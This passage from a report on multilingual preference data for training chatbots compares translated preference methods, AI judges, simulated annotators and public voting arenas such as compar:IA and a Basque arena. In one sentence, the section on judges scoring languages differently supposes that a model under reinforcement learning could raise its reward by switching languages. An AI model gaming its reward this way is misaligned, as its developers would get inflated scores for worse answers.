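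For questions about manners, the same rule could reject the answer that local people prefer. A sum that disagrees with the English answer is usually wrong, but different advice about manners may reflect a different custom. If the advice in the English reference is to ask for more food, a Tagalog answer that recommends waiting for an offer will probably be among the furthest from it. The method would then train the model not to give that advice, even if most Tagalog speakers would choose it.

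Zhang and colleagues criticize another method, LIDR, for a related reason. LIDR always labels the answer translated from English as better than the one the model wrote in the other language. This could directly teach a model to write translationese, whereas the comparisons that Dang and colleagues made at Cohere mostly taught one to avoid it.

### CAPO: corrected translations

In *CAPO*, Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025) built preference pairs from existing collections of machine translations that human translators had corrected. The prompt is a request to translate an English sentence, the corrected translation is the preferred answer, and the uncorrected one is the rejected answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 pairs in each of eight languages: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, German, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese.

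In one German pair, the program had left the English word "turncoat" untranslated, and the corrected version says "Verräter" (traitor). The untuned model scored the faulty sentence higher. Ordinary DPO narrowed the difference. CAPO, which adds a term to DPO's formula based on the ratio of the two answers' log-probabilities, reversed it. Across languages, CAPO was 16% better than DPO at scoring corrected translations above raw ones, but it was worse in English.

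Some translation pairs don't contain a preference. In another German example, translated from an English sentence about a woman who "bails him out", the preferred and rejected versions are identical, presumably because the translator saw nothing to fix. A model can't learn from this pair which wording is better.

Corrections also have to keep the meaning of the original. A translator could replace "pakiusap" with "po", and a model could learn from this how to sound polite in Tagalog. But the translator has to keep the advice to ask for more food, even if they think a guest should wait.

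### What translated choices leave out

The table shows how each method decides which answer is better.

| Method | Source of the choice | Do speakers of the other language judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Okapi | ChatGPT's ranking of English translations | No |
| MPO | Choices in an English safety dataset | No |
| Implicit cross-lingual rewarding | A model tuned on GPT-4's English choices | No |
| CM-Align | Similarity to an English answer | No |
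| CAPO | Translators' corrections | Yes, but only the wording |

A preference dataset translated from English into Tagalog contains no new information about what Tagalog speakers want, however many comparisons it has. If everyone in Manila decided tomorrow that guests should never ask for more food, the dataset would stay the same. Training on it can still make a model more helpful in Tagalog, because many preferences are widely shared and the model may already write the language well.

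However, the missing information may already be in the model, because its pretraining text includes advice, arguments and stories by Tagalog speakers. In the World Values Survey test by Wedgwood and colleagues, models came closer to people's answers when asked to predict how someone from a country would answer than when answering in the local language. A developer could therefore ask a model which answer a Tagalog speaker would prefer, and use its choices as preference data. Whether this works depends on how often those choices match the speakers' own.

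### AI judges and native speakers

MENLO tests this match directly. Whitehouse and colleagues wrote prompts in English, and native speakers translated and adapted them to 47 language varieties, for example by changing a holiday to a local one. Models including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick wrote two answers to each prompt. At least three people from the region then rated both answers from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities.

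| Quality | What people judged | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Clear, correct language, like an expert native speaker's | What would you change about your country's schools? |
| Tone | Whether the answer is helpful, engaging and fair | A user says they have felt stuck for weeks |
| Localized tone | Local expressions and cultural sensitivity | How would you politely ask for a second helping? |
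| Localized factuality | Accuracy about the place | How might you help a host family prepare for a holiday? |

The result is 6,423 pairs, or about 137 per variety. Annotators agreed closely, with a score of 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

AI judges that hadn't been trained on these annotators' ratings often disagreed with them. The best, GPT-4.1, reached the same verdict (which answer is better, or a tie) 59.2% of the time when it rated both answers together and 41.7% when it rated each separately. Training on the human ratings raised Llama 4 Scout's agreement from 56.3% to 62.6%. Whitehouse and colleagues describe the trained judge's agreement as comparable to that of human annotators, but it disagreed with the annotators on more than a third of the verdicts. Some of these disagreements may involve close pairs, where a small difference in ratings turns a tie into a win.

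A smaller trained judge was right 82.1% of the time in Turkish but only 37.9% in Bangladeshi Bengali. With roughly 38 test pairs per variety, these figures are imprecise, but the difference is too large to be mostly chance. Training on English pairs alone also gave worse results across the 47 varieties.

The AI judges' ratings matched people's least closely on local facts. Before training, the smaller judge scored 22.5 out of 100 for agreement with people on local facts, compared with 43.1 on tone. Training barely helped with local facts, probably because a judge can't learn facts such as how families celebrate a particular holiday from ratings of other answers.

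The team then used the smaller judge to tune a chatbot. People and a different trained judge compared the tuned version with the original in the same ten languages.

| Judge | New version wins | New version loses | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.7% | 35.2% | 9.1% |
| AI | 69.7% | 9.6% | 20.7% |

People did prefer the new version, so synthetic feedback can improve a model's answers. But the AI judge's figures imply a net gain of 60 points, compared with the 20 that people reported. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that AI judges favour "a stylistic caricature of native-like quality". For example, such a judge might rate a Tagalog answer highly for having "po" in every clause, even though this might irritate a Tagalog speaker. Most reported gains from synthetic preference data were also measured by AI judges, so they may be too high as well.

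### Training a judge in 72 languages

mR3 covers 72 languages, but its training data includes much more than human preferences. Anugraha and colleagues started with over 3 million examples, including arena votes and HelpSteer3-Preference, as well as questions about general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. GPT-4.1 wrote the scoring criteria for datasets that had none, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the reasoning that mR3 would learn to imitate.

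The team kept an example only if the larger model reached the recorded verdict in three settings: with everything in English, with translated instructions, and with both instructions and reasoning in the other language. They then removed examples that a smaller model could solve reliably, and selected 100,000 of the rest.

This filtering removes errors, but it can also remove local preferences. If Tagalog speakers chose an answer for a reason that GPT-OSS-120B didn't recognize, the filter would discard the example as a mistake. mR3 would then learn mainly from the human choices that an existing model could explain.

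Training improved the underlying model's accuracy from 84.3% to 86.1% on MM-Eval, a benchmark in 18 languages. mR3 still worked best when both its instructions and its reasoning were in English. Twenty native speakers of 12 languages also rated its reasoning in those languages from 1 to 3. They gave it 2.78 for factual accuracy, compared with 2.06 for the untrained model. This is good evidence that its reasoning improved, but the speakers weren't asked whether they shared its preferences.

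### A preference for translationese

AI judges sometimes prefer machine-translated text to human-written text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in 30 languages in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*. They gave judges a human-written text and a version of it machine-translated into another language and back. Each judge saw the pair in both orders, and the team counted only verdicts that stayed the same.

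GPT-4o chose the machine version more often in languages with fewer resources. Judges also tended to choose it when their internal representation of the text was closer to English, or when the text was easier to predict from an English translation. These are correlations, but they suggest how a judge might come to prefer "pakiusap" to "po".

The team trained a judge to separate these features from the quality of the text. On one test, it chose the machine version in 8.3% of its consistent verdicts, compared with 24.7% for an ordinary fine-tuned judge. A judge with no preference would choose the machine version about half the time, so even the ordinary judge usually favored the human text.

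### The same answer, different scores

A judge can rank answers correctly in every language and still give higher scores in some. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* reports a July 2026 test of eight judges and reward models on the same content in 23 languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, average scores differed by about half a point between languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic scored high, while English, French and Italian scored low. The reward models tended to give higher scores in languages with less web text (a correlation of −0.81).

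The difference cancels out when a judge compares two answers in the same language, but it matters when a developer keeps every answer that scores above a fixed cut-off. The share of answers accepted this way differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages, even though the judges usually ranked pairs correctly.

One reward model gave a bad answer to a loaded question about free speech a score of −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version passed the cut-off. A developer who filtered synthetic data with a cut-off like this could end up with worse answers in lower-resource languages. During reinforcement learning, a model might also raise its score by switching languages.

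Judges also gave higher scores when they were less certain about the text, but this explains only part of the difference. The pattern persisted in GPT-4.1-mini, whose averages differed by about 0.6 points. A developer could set a separate cut-off for each language, but software that identifies languages makes mistakes when a prompt mixes languages. In one test with English and Hindi, these mistakes raised the share of accepted answers from 50% to 75%.

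### Simulated annotators

A developer can ask an AI judge to choose as a particular person would, instead of asking it which answer is better. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces this idea to Argyle and colleagues, who gave a language model demographic profiles and reproduced broad patterns in American political surveys. Bisbee and colleagues later found that simulated answers can misrepresent both whole populations and the differences within them.

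PRISM-X is a close test of whether an AI judge can replace human preferences between chatbot answers. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each returning participant, using the person's demographics, stated values and description of how an AI should behave. GPT-4o then ranked the same four models that the participant had ranked. In one version it read the participant's real conversations with the models, and in another it had its own conversations with them.

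| Who chose | Matches the participant's favourite model |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 40.1% |
| The participant, using a different rating method | 68.8% |

People aren't perfectly consistent, so 68.8% is a fairer target than 100%. Even with the real conversations, GPT-4o got only about a third of the way from guessing to that target.

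Simulation did much better at predicting the preferences of the group as a whole. The models' overall popularity with simulated participants had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with their popularity with real ones. But a high correlation is easy to get with only four models, and the simulation that read the real conversations swapped the top two. Simulated participants may therefore be good enough for comparing the overall popularity of several models, but poor substitutes for the individual choices that make up preference data. Simulated participants were also much more alike than real participants and more influenced by an answer's position on the screen.

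PRISM's participants all spoke English, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model can imitate people who don't. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) provide evidence from a smaller language in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They had 37 models answer a Lithuanian questionnaire about work as if they were particular employees, and compared the models' answers with real ones. Their similarity score combines six properties, including the distribution of answers and the correlations between them.

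| Source of the answers | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| Best language model | 0.81 |
| Statistical model without a language model | 0.82 |
| The same employees' real answers | 0.89 |

The statistical model learned from other Lithuanian employees' answers, so it had information that the language models mostly lacked. The language models still came close to matching it, which supports the case for simulation. They also captured some group differences. Changing an employee's stated role moved the simulated answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46.

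Other results were worse. Each simulated person's answers varied less than a real person's, with a standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 1.19. A model trained on simulated answers predicted real ones less accurately than guessing the average would. Giving the language models examples of real answers didn't close the gap.

A questionnaire about work is different from a choice between chatbot answers, but simulated responses that vary too little would be a problem for both. If 60% of Tagalog speakers would ask for more food and 40% would wait, a simulation might have nearly everyone ask. Preference tuning can already erase minority preferences, and such a simulation would remove them from the data before training began.

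Researchers can look for such errors by comparing more than averages. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of ways to validate simulated respondents, describes a study that compared simulated answers with World Values Survey data from five countries. It also examined variation, bias in one direction and changes between prompts. These checks all require real answers, so a developer with no preference data from real Tagalog speakers can't tell whether its simulated ones are accurate.

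### Spreading a few hundred human choices

A compromise is to collect a small number of human choices and use them to label many more answers automatically. Galatolo and Beloucif used up to 500 labelled comparisons to train a simple classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones by a model's internal activity. The classifier then labelled up to 50,000 other pairs, which they used for preference tuning.

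The results also show why asking a model to judge may not be enough. Qwen3 14B matched 89.9% of GPT-4's choices in Nectar and 71.2% in UltraFeedback, but only 47.2% of the human choices in HH-RLHF, which is no better than guessing. The classifier matched 57% to 62%, and HH-RLHF's annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time.

With the same 500 human labels, tuning on the classifier's choices worked better than tuning on the human choices alone. In most settings, it was also competitive with training on 50 to 100 times as many original labels. But these experiments used English datasets and an AI judge. In the only test on preferences outside English, a classifier recognized the preferred answers in OpenAssistant 65% to 69% of the time in seven widely spoken languages. The team also tested classifiers on sentiment in low-resource African languages, which is a different task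 from recognizing which answer people prefer. Accuracy was above 70% in most of these languages but only 58% to 60% in Amharic.

*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* similarly trains a model on thousands of comparisons in several languages so that it can adapt to a new language with as few as 100 examples. The experiments used Okapi, so even the examples in the new language contain ChatGPT's choices, but the method could use speakers' choices instead.

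At the Telugu rate in the earlier cost example, 500 comparisons would cost $1,875 in wages. A developer could use a classifier to extend these human preferences to other responses, and could also use them to check an AI judge. The main risk is that the classifier would apply them to subjects they don't cover. For example, Telugu speakers' choices about recipes and exam advice may be a poor guide to how they want a chatbot to discuss marriage.

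## Can speakers and public bodies collect preference data themselves?

Volunteers, universities and the French government have all collected preference data without hiring a data vendor. Basque speakers, for example, made nearly 13,000 comparisons in two weeks. So people will judge answers in their own language for little or no pay. But the organisers have mostly used the results to rank models rather than train them.

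The table below compares four projects as described in their own papers: *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) and *INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025).

| | OpenAssistant | compar:IA | Basque arena | IndoPref |
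|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Open-source volunteers | French government | University of the Basque Country | Researchers in Indonesia and the United States |
| People | Over 13,500 volunteers | Over 300,000 visitors | About 1,680 participants | 17 annotators |
| Preferences | Rankings of replies in 35 languages | About 150,000 votes, mostly in French | 12,890 | 4,099 |
| Reward | Points and leaderboards | Free use of the models | Prizes for activity | Not stated |
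| Access to the data | Open, for any use | Open, with limits on training | Open | Open |
| Main use by the organisers | Training chatbots | Ranking models | Ranking 21 models | Testing 12 AI judges |

Some volunteer projects collect example answers, not comparisons between answers. Cohere's Aya dataset, for instance, consists of prompts and answers that volunteers wrote in dozens of languages.

### OpenAssistant

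OpenAssistant's website divided the work into small tasks. One volunteer wrote a prompt, others replied as if they were the chatbot, and others rated and ranked the replies. Machines wrote only 8,576 of the 161,443 messages. A volunteer who disliked every reply could therefore write a better one, which annotators who judge a model's answers usually can't do.

Several volunteers ranked the same replies, and their rankings could conflict. Kilcher and colleagues merged them with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting system. Suppose seven volunteers rank three replies like this:

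| Ranking, best first | Volunteers |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 |
| B, C, A | 2 |
| C, A, B | 2 |

Five of the seven volunteers prefer A to B, five prefer B to C, and four prefer C to A, so the majorities form a circle. The standard version of Tideman's method accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that contradict those already accepted. It accepts A over B and B over C, then skips C over A, which makes the final ranking A, B, C. Someone who sees only this ranking can't tell that most volunteers preferred C to A.

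The volunteers earned points instead of money. They earned more for writing a reply than for writing a prompt, and they earned extra points if other volunteers ranked their reply highly. This probably encouraged careful replies, but it also rewarded volunteers for guessing what others would like.

Publicity strongly affected which languages the volunteers used. English came first because the project grew out of the English-speaking open-source community. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large amount of Spanish to promotion by well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning, and thank the YouTuber Carlos Santana. A public project can therefore change its mix of languages quickly if the right people promote it.

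A small number of volunteers also supplied a large share of the data. The average volunteer completed about 46 tasks, but the most active did far more. In a language with few volunteers, one very active volunteer could write many of the replies and rank many of the rest.

Only 270 people, about 2% of the volunteers, answered a survey about themselves. Of these, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. The organisers announced the survey on the project's chat server, so active members were more likely to see it. Active members also produced much of the data, so the respondents may be more typical of the main contributors than of the average volunteer.

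OpenAssistant is the only one of the four projects whose organisers report training on their own preference data. Their results for two versions of Meta's LLaMA with 30 billion parameters were mixed:

| Test | After example answers | After RLHF as well |
|---|---|---|
| Average on general language tests | 68.0 | 68.5 |
| Rating on a chatbot test | 979 | 1,068 |
| Programming | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the human-written replies were part of the problem. OpenAI's annotators had ranked answers from the model they were helping to train, while OpenAssistant's reward models learned from replies written by people and then had to score replies written by a model. These results also don't show whether the Spanish or German rankings improved answers in those languages.

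### How compar:IA collects votes

compar:IA avoids this mismatch because its visitors compare answers from models. The French Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the government's digital directorate, opened the site in October 2024. They had wanted to make it easier to train models on French without infringing copyright.

Visitors tick a box agreeing to the reuse of their data, then type anything they like to two anonymous models. They can continue the conversation with both, react to individual messages or vote for the better conversation overall. The site then names the models and estimates how much electricity they used. Visitors don't need an account, and they get no pay, badges or personal ranking.

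The reported number of votes varies by source. Termignon and colleagues report more than 250,000 by 7 February 2026, but one passage in their paper suggests that this includes reactions to single messages. In mid-June the counter on compar:IA's website showed only 226,277 votes. At about the same time, the French Ministry of Culture's *Jeux de données compar:IA* listed 149,000 published votes and 92,800 published reactions. The totals for each model on the June leaderboard, in compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard*, add up to about 147,000 comparisons. The safest figure for votes comparing two conversations is therefore about 150,000.

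About 89% of the data is in French and 9% in English. Danish comes fourth with 0.3%, just behind Spanish.

Schools and universities use compar:IA widely, and almost a third of the prompts concern science, technology or education. PIX, a national platform that teaches and certifies digital skills, has added the site to its AI course. The compar:IA team expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site through the course in 2026. If one in ten of them voted once, the number of published votes would double.

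Lessons bring in people who might never otherwise visit an arena. But a student who has to complete an exercise may vote without reading both answers. The site doesn't record anyone's age or occupation, so researchers can't separate students' votes from other visitors' votes.

### Who can train on the votes?

The French government publishes compar:IA's data under its standard open licence, after removing the about 5% of conversations that seem to contain personal information. But the terms allow people to use answers from proprietary models and some downloadable ones only for analysis and evaluation, not for training.

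This affects many comparisons, because a single restricted answer makes a pair unusable for ordinary preference tuning. Proprietary models supplied about a third of the answers counted on the June leaderboard. If the site paired models at random, about 55% of comparisons would contain at least one proprietary answer. Answers from the restricted downloadable models would make still more pairs unusable.

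A developer can still take the French prompts and generate new answers with a model whose terms allow training on its outputs. But the old votes don't apply to the new answers, so someone would have to judge them.

The restriction may also favour the companies that impose it. A company presumably needs no one's permission to train on its own model's answers, so it could also train on French voters' reactions to them, while a university or a small competitor could only study those reactions.

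It is hard to tell who has used the data, because anyone can download it from the government's portal without asking. On Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, 778 people had requested access by February 2026. In October 2025, Termignon and colleagues surveyed people who had requested access, and 25 replied. About 17 were academics or other researchers, and five represented companies. Eight had mostly used the data to train models, six for research and five for evaluation.

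The paper's acknowledgements mention AI labs that reused the datasets, some without disclosing it publicly. They don't name the labs or specify whether they used the data to train models or only to test them. Staff at Google, Meta, Mistral AI and Cohere also gave the project advice or feedback. This shows that large developers are interested in the project, but not that any of them has trained on the votes.

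### Expansion beyond France

The team began adapting the site to other languages in November 2025. By mid-2026 it had chosen Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania as pilot countries. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which recognises open projects that serve the public, lists versions in French, English, Danish, Swedish and Lithuanian. The software is open source, so another government or a university could run its own copy.

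Danes can already compare models on AI-arenaen, a public Danish site that also reports the environmental impact of each prompt. DataEthics.eu's *Are you all for European Values, Chose a European AI Service* describes one such comparison and concludes that Chinese, American and European models each reflected the values of their place of origin. This was one reviewer's impression, but other people can check it on the site with their own questions.

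The participating countries have not yet decided how to share control. So far the French team has made a separate agreement with each partner, and it hopes to develop a shared European project. The decision matters for data ownership because whoever runs the site chooses the models, the licence and what to record about voters.

### Basque and Estonian arenas

The University of the Basque Country collected 12,890 preferences in 14 days, an average of nearly eight per participant. Any Basque speaker could take part after registering their education and level of Basque. For each pair of answers, participants chose which had better content and which had better language, or called a tie. If the two choices conflicted, they also judged which answer was better overall.

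Sainz and colleagues separated language from content because many models still make mistakes in Basque. With only one vote, a visitor might choose the answer with worse content because the other one is ungrammatical, and a developer could not tell the reason for the choice.

The prizes attracted participants, but some cheated by voting as fast as they could. The team used automatic checks and manual review to find and ban them. OpenAssistant had a similar problem with spam, although it offered only points.

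The arena compared 17 new versions of a small Llama model with the original, a larger Basque model, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the overall scores for four of the 21 models.

| Model | Content and language combined | Language only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,188 | 1,093 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,153 | 1,082 |
| Larger Basque model (70 billion parameters) | 1,141 | 1,083 |
| Original small Llama (8 billion parameters) | 722 | 783 |

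The university's larger model came close to the commercial ones overall and matched them in language quality. This was the result of training on Basque text and machine-generated English examples, because the votes were collected afterwards. Sainz and colleagues released the votes for others to use in preference tuning but did no such tuning themselves.

Adding machine-made example answers to the training of some small models raised their scores in the arena's votes by nearly 100 points but barely changed their results on standard tests. Without the participants' votes, the team might have concluded that the examples were hardly worth using.

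Automatic tests in Basque were still useful, because models' average scores on them had a correlation of more than 0.80 with their arena rankings. Average scores on Spanish tests did not correlate with the rankings, and the correlation for English tests was too weak to be statistically significant. A short arena can therefore show developers which automatic tests to trust between rounds of voting.

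Estonia has a similar public arena. *EstLLM*, a 2026 paper on adapting models to Estonian, used the arena's votes to rank models and reports that one adapted model with 8 billion parameters tied with several much larger ones for first place among downloadable models. As in the Basque project, the votes showed that adapting a small model had worked.

### IndoPref

IndoPref relied on 17 annotators aged 20 to 55 instead of a public website. Eleven were students, and nine of the 17 studied or worked in information technology. Native speakers wrote many of the prompts from scratch and adapted others from teaching materials, articles and websites.

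Two groups of annotators rated every answer from 1 to 5 for relevance and fluency and chose an overall favourite for each prompt. Each of the 522 prompts had five answers, which makes 5,220 possible pairs. The dataset has 4,099 comparisons, presumably because the remaining pairs had equal ratings.

The two groups agreed very closely, scoring 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency, where 1 is perfect agreement. Detailed instructions probably helped. For example, a correct answer to a mathematics question could get at most 3 out of 5 for relevance if it showed no working. An answer to a sensitive question got full marks if it was neutral, avoided controversy, and either fully explained a refusal or suggested an alternative. The comparisons therefore reflect the designers' criteria as well as the annotators' tastes, as OpenAI's comparisons did.

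Wiyono and colleagues used the data to test 12 models as judges. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the annotators on 74.3% of pairs. It did much better on creative writing (81.7%) than on translation (58.0%), where no model exceeded 60.9%. When the team translated the judging instructions into Indonesian, GPT-4.1's agreement fell from 69.8% to 63.5%, while Gemini's hardly changed. Developers could use such results to choose an AI judge for Indonesian, even if they don't train on the data.

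### Who votes?

Self-selection is the most obvious weakness of public arenas. Termignon and colleagues expect compar:IA's visitors to be more interested in AI and digital tools than other people. Visitors also know their prompts may become public, so they are less likely to ask about work or health problems. Some come to test the models and may ask shorter, simpler questions than they would normally ask a chatbot.

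The French AI school aivancity has criticised compar:IA's ranking as more participatory than rigorous. compar:IA itself warns that the ranking shows which answers users like, not which are accurate. The criticism is fair for a quality ranking, but preference data is meant to be subjective. The bigger problem for training is that nobody knows whose preferences the votes represent.

compar:IA could ask. The Basque arena required participants to register their education and language level, and 1,680 people still took part. Most of them had a university degree and spoke Basque natively or very well. Because the team had recorded this, researchers could check whether less educated participants preferred different models, or give their votes more weight. compar:IA's designers chose not to collect such information, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid putting people off. They are considering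 optional questions.

Even detailed records can't represent people who never visit. A public body could invite a random sample of the population to vote and compare their choices with those of ordinary visitors. If the two groups mostly agreed, the larger set of visitors' votes would be more trustworthy. Meta's Community Alignment project surveyed nationally representative samples in five countries, so this is practical for a well-funded organiser.

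Paid annotators are not a representative sample either. Nvidia's multilingual annotators had to write good English, which excluded many people who could have voted on compar:IA. Paid annotation and public voting have different gaps, and a developer could use both.

### Unpaid work

Open data lets companies profit from volunteers' unpaid work. OpenAssistant's licence allows any company to use the volunteers' replies and rankings without paying them. Visitors to compar:IA get free use of more than 100 models in return, but French taxpayers fund the site, including the fees that companies charge for their models' answers.

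Publishing preference data makes it available to people who couldn't afford to collect it. A university that wants French comparisons can download them from compar:IA, whereas only OpenAI can use the feedback that ChatGPT's users give for free. Restricting public data to non-commercial use would stop companies from profiting from it, but it would also exclude small businesses and give large developers less reason to improve their models' French.

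Payment might attract people who need the money and would not compare answers for free. But the Basque prizes show that rewarding quantity also attracts cheats, and organisers have to verify the identity of anyone they pay. Prizes for careful explanations, or a fixed payment to a limited number of registered participants, might avoid some of these problems.

### Differences within a language

A public body usually represents one country, but its language may be spoken in many. Most of the world's French speakers live outside France, and compar:IA doesn't record where its visitors live. People in Senegal can vote on the site, but researchers can't identify their votes to check whether they prefer different answers. Termignon and colleagues also warn that the site's publicity may encourage questions about French culture.

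IndoPref's annotators were all native speakers of Indonesian, but about 70% of Indonesian speakers learned it as a second language, often after a regional language such as Javanese. Wiyono and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators came from a fairly narrow range of backgrounds. The annotators' idea of fluent Indonesian may differ from that of someone who speaks Javanese at home.

Separate local projects would help only if they recorded more than the language of each vote. Belgium, Senegal and Quebec could each run a copy of compar:IA and label the votes by place. A developer could then see where preferences differ between the three places, instead of combining all the votes under "French".

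### What 100 languages would take

compar:IA aims to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each new language. The table shows what different readings of that target would require. It assumes that each participant votes as often as in the Basque arena. The last column shows what it would cost to pay voters $15 an hour if each vote took ten minutes.

| Votes per language | Votes for 100 languages | Participants per language | Pay for 100 languages |
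|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2 million | 2,600 | $5 million |
| 50,000 | 5 million | 6,500 | $12.5 million |
| 90,000 | 9 million | 11,700 | $22.5 million |

These totals are realistic. LMArena alone had collected more than 3.5 million votes by September 2025, according to the investment research firm Contrary Research. In a language with eight million speakers, 6,500 participants would be about one person in 1,200. Even the highest wage bill, which excludes computing and staff, is small compared with what a major AI lab spends on human data each year.

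Collecting votes this way is difficult because every language needs its own publicity. In France, which has about 68 million people, compar:IA received 150,000 votes in 20 months, or 2.2 per 1,000 inhabitants. At that rate, Sweden would produce about 23,000 votes over the same period, Denmark 13,000 and Lithuania 6,000. Of these, only Sweden would reach the lowest figure in the table.

The Basque arena suggests that smaller communities can collect more votes per speaker. Assuming Basque has about 800,000 speakers, the arena collected 16 votes per 1,000 speakers in two weeks, seven times compar:IA's figure for France. Many speakers may have taken part because few companies pay attention to their language. But prizes helped, and such a campaign may not keep working for a year.

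An arena also needs models that can write the language. If both answers are full of mistakes, a vote shows only which is less bad, and a tie looks the same as a tie between two good answers. Where models write a language this poorly, speakers and public bodies may have to collect text and example answers first.

New arenas can get more votes for each pair of models by offering fewer models. The Basque arena's 21 models formed 210 pairs, which received an average of 61 votes each. compar:IA's June leaderboard had 112 models, which form 6,216 pairs, so 20,000 votes would give each pair an average of only about three.

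The choice of models also determines how many votes developers can train on. If 55% of comparisons contained a proprietary answer, as estimated for compar:IA, an arena would need about 44,000 votes to get 20,000 without one. It could instead offer only models whose licences allow training, but it might attract fewer visitors, since many people come to try the best-known chatbots.
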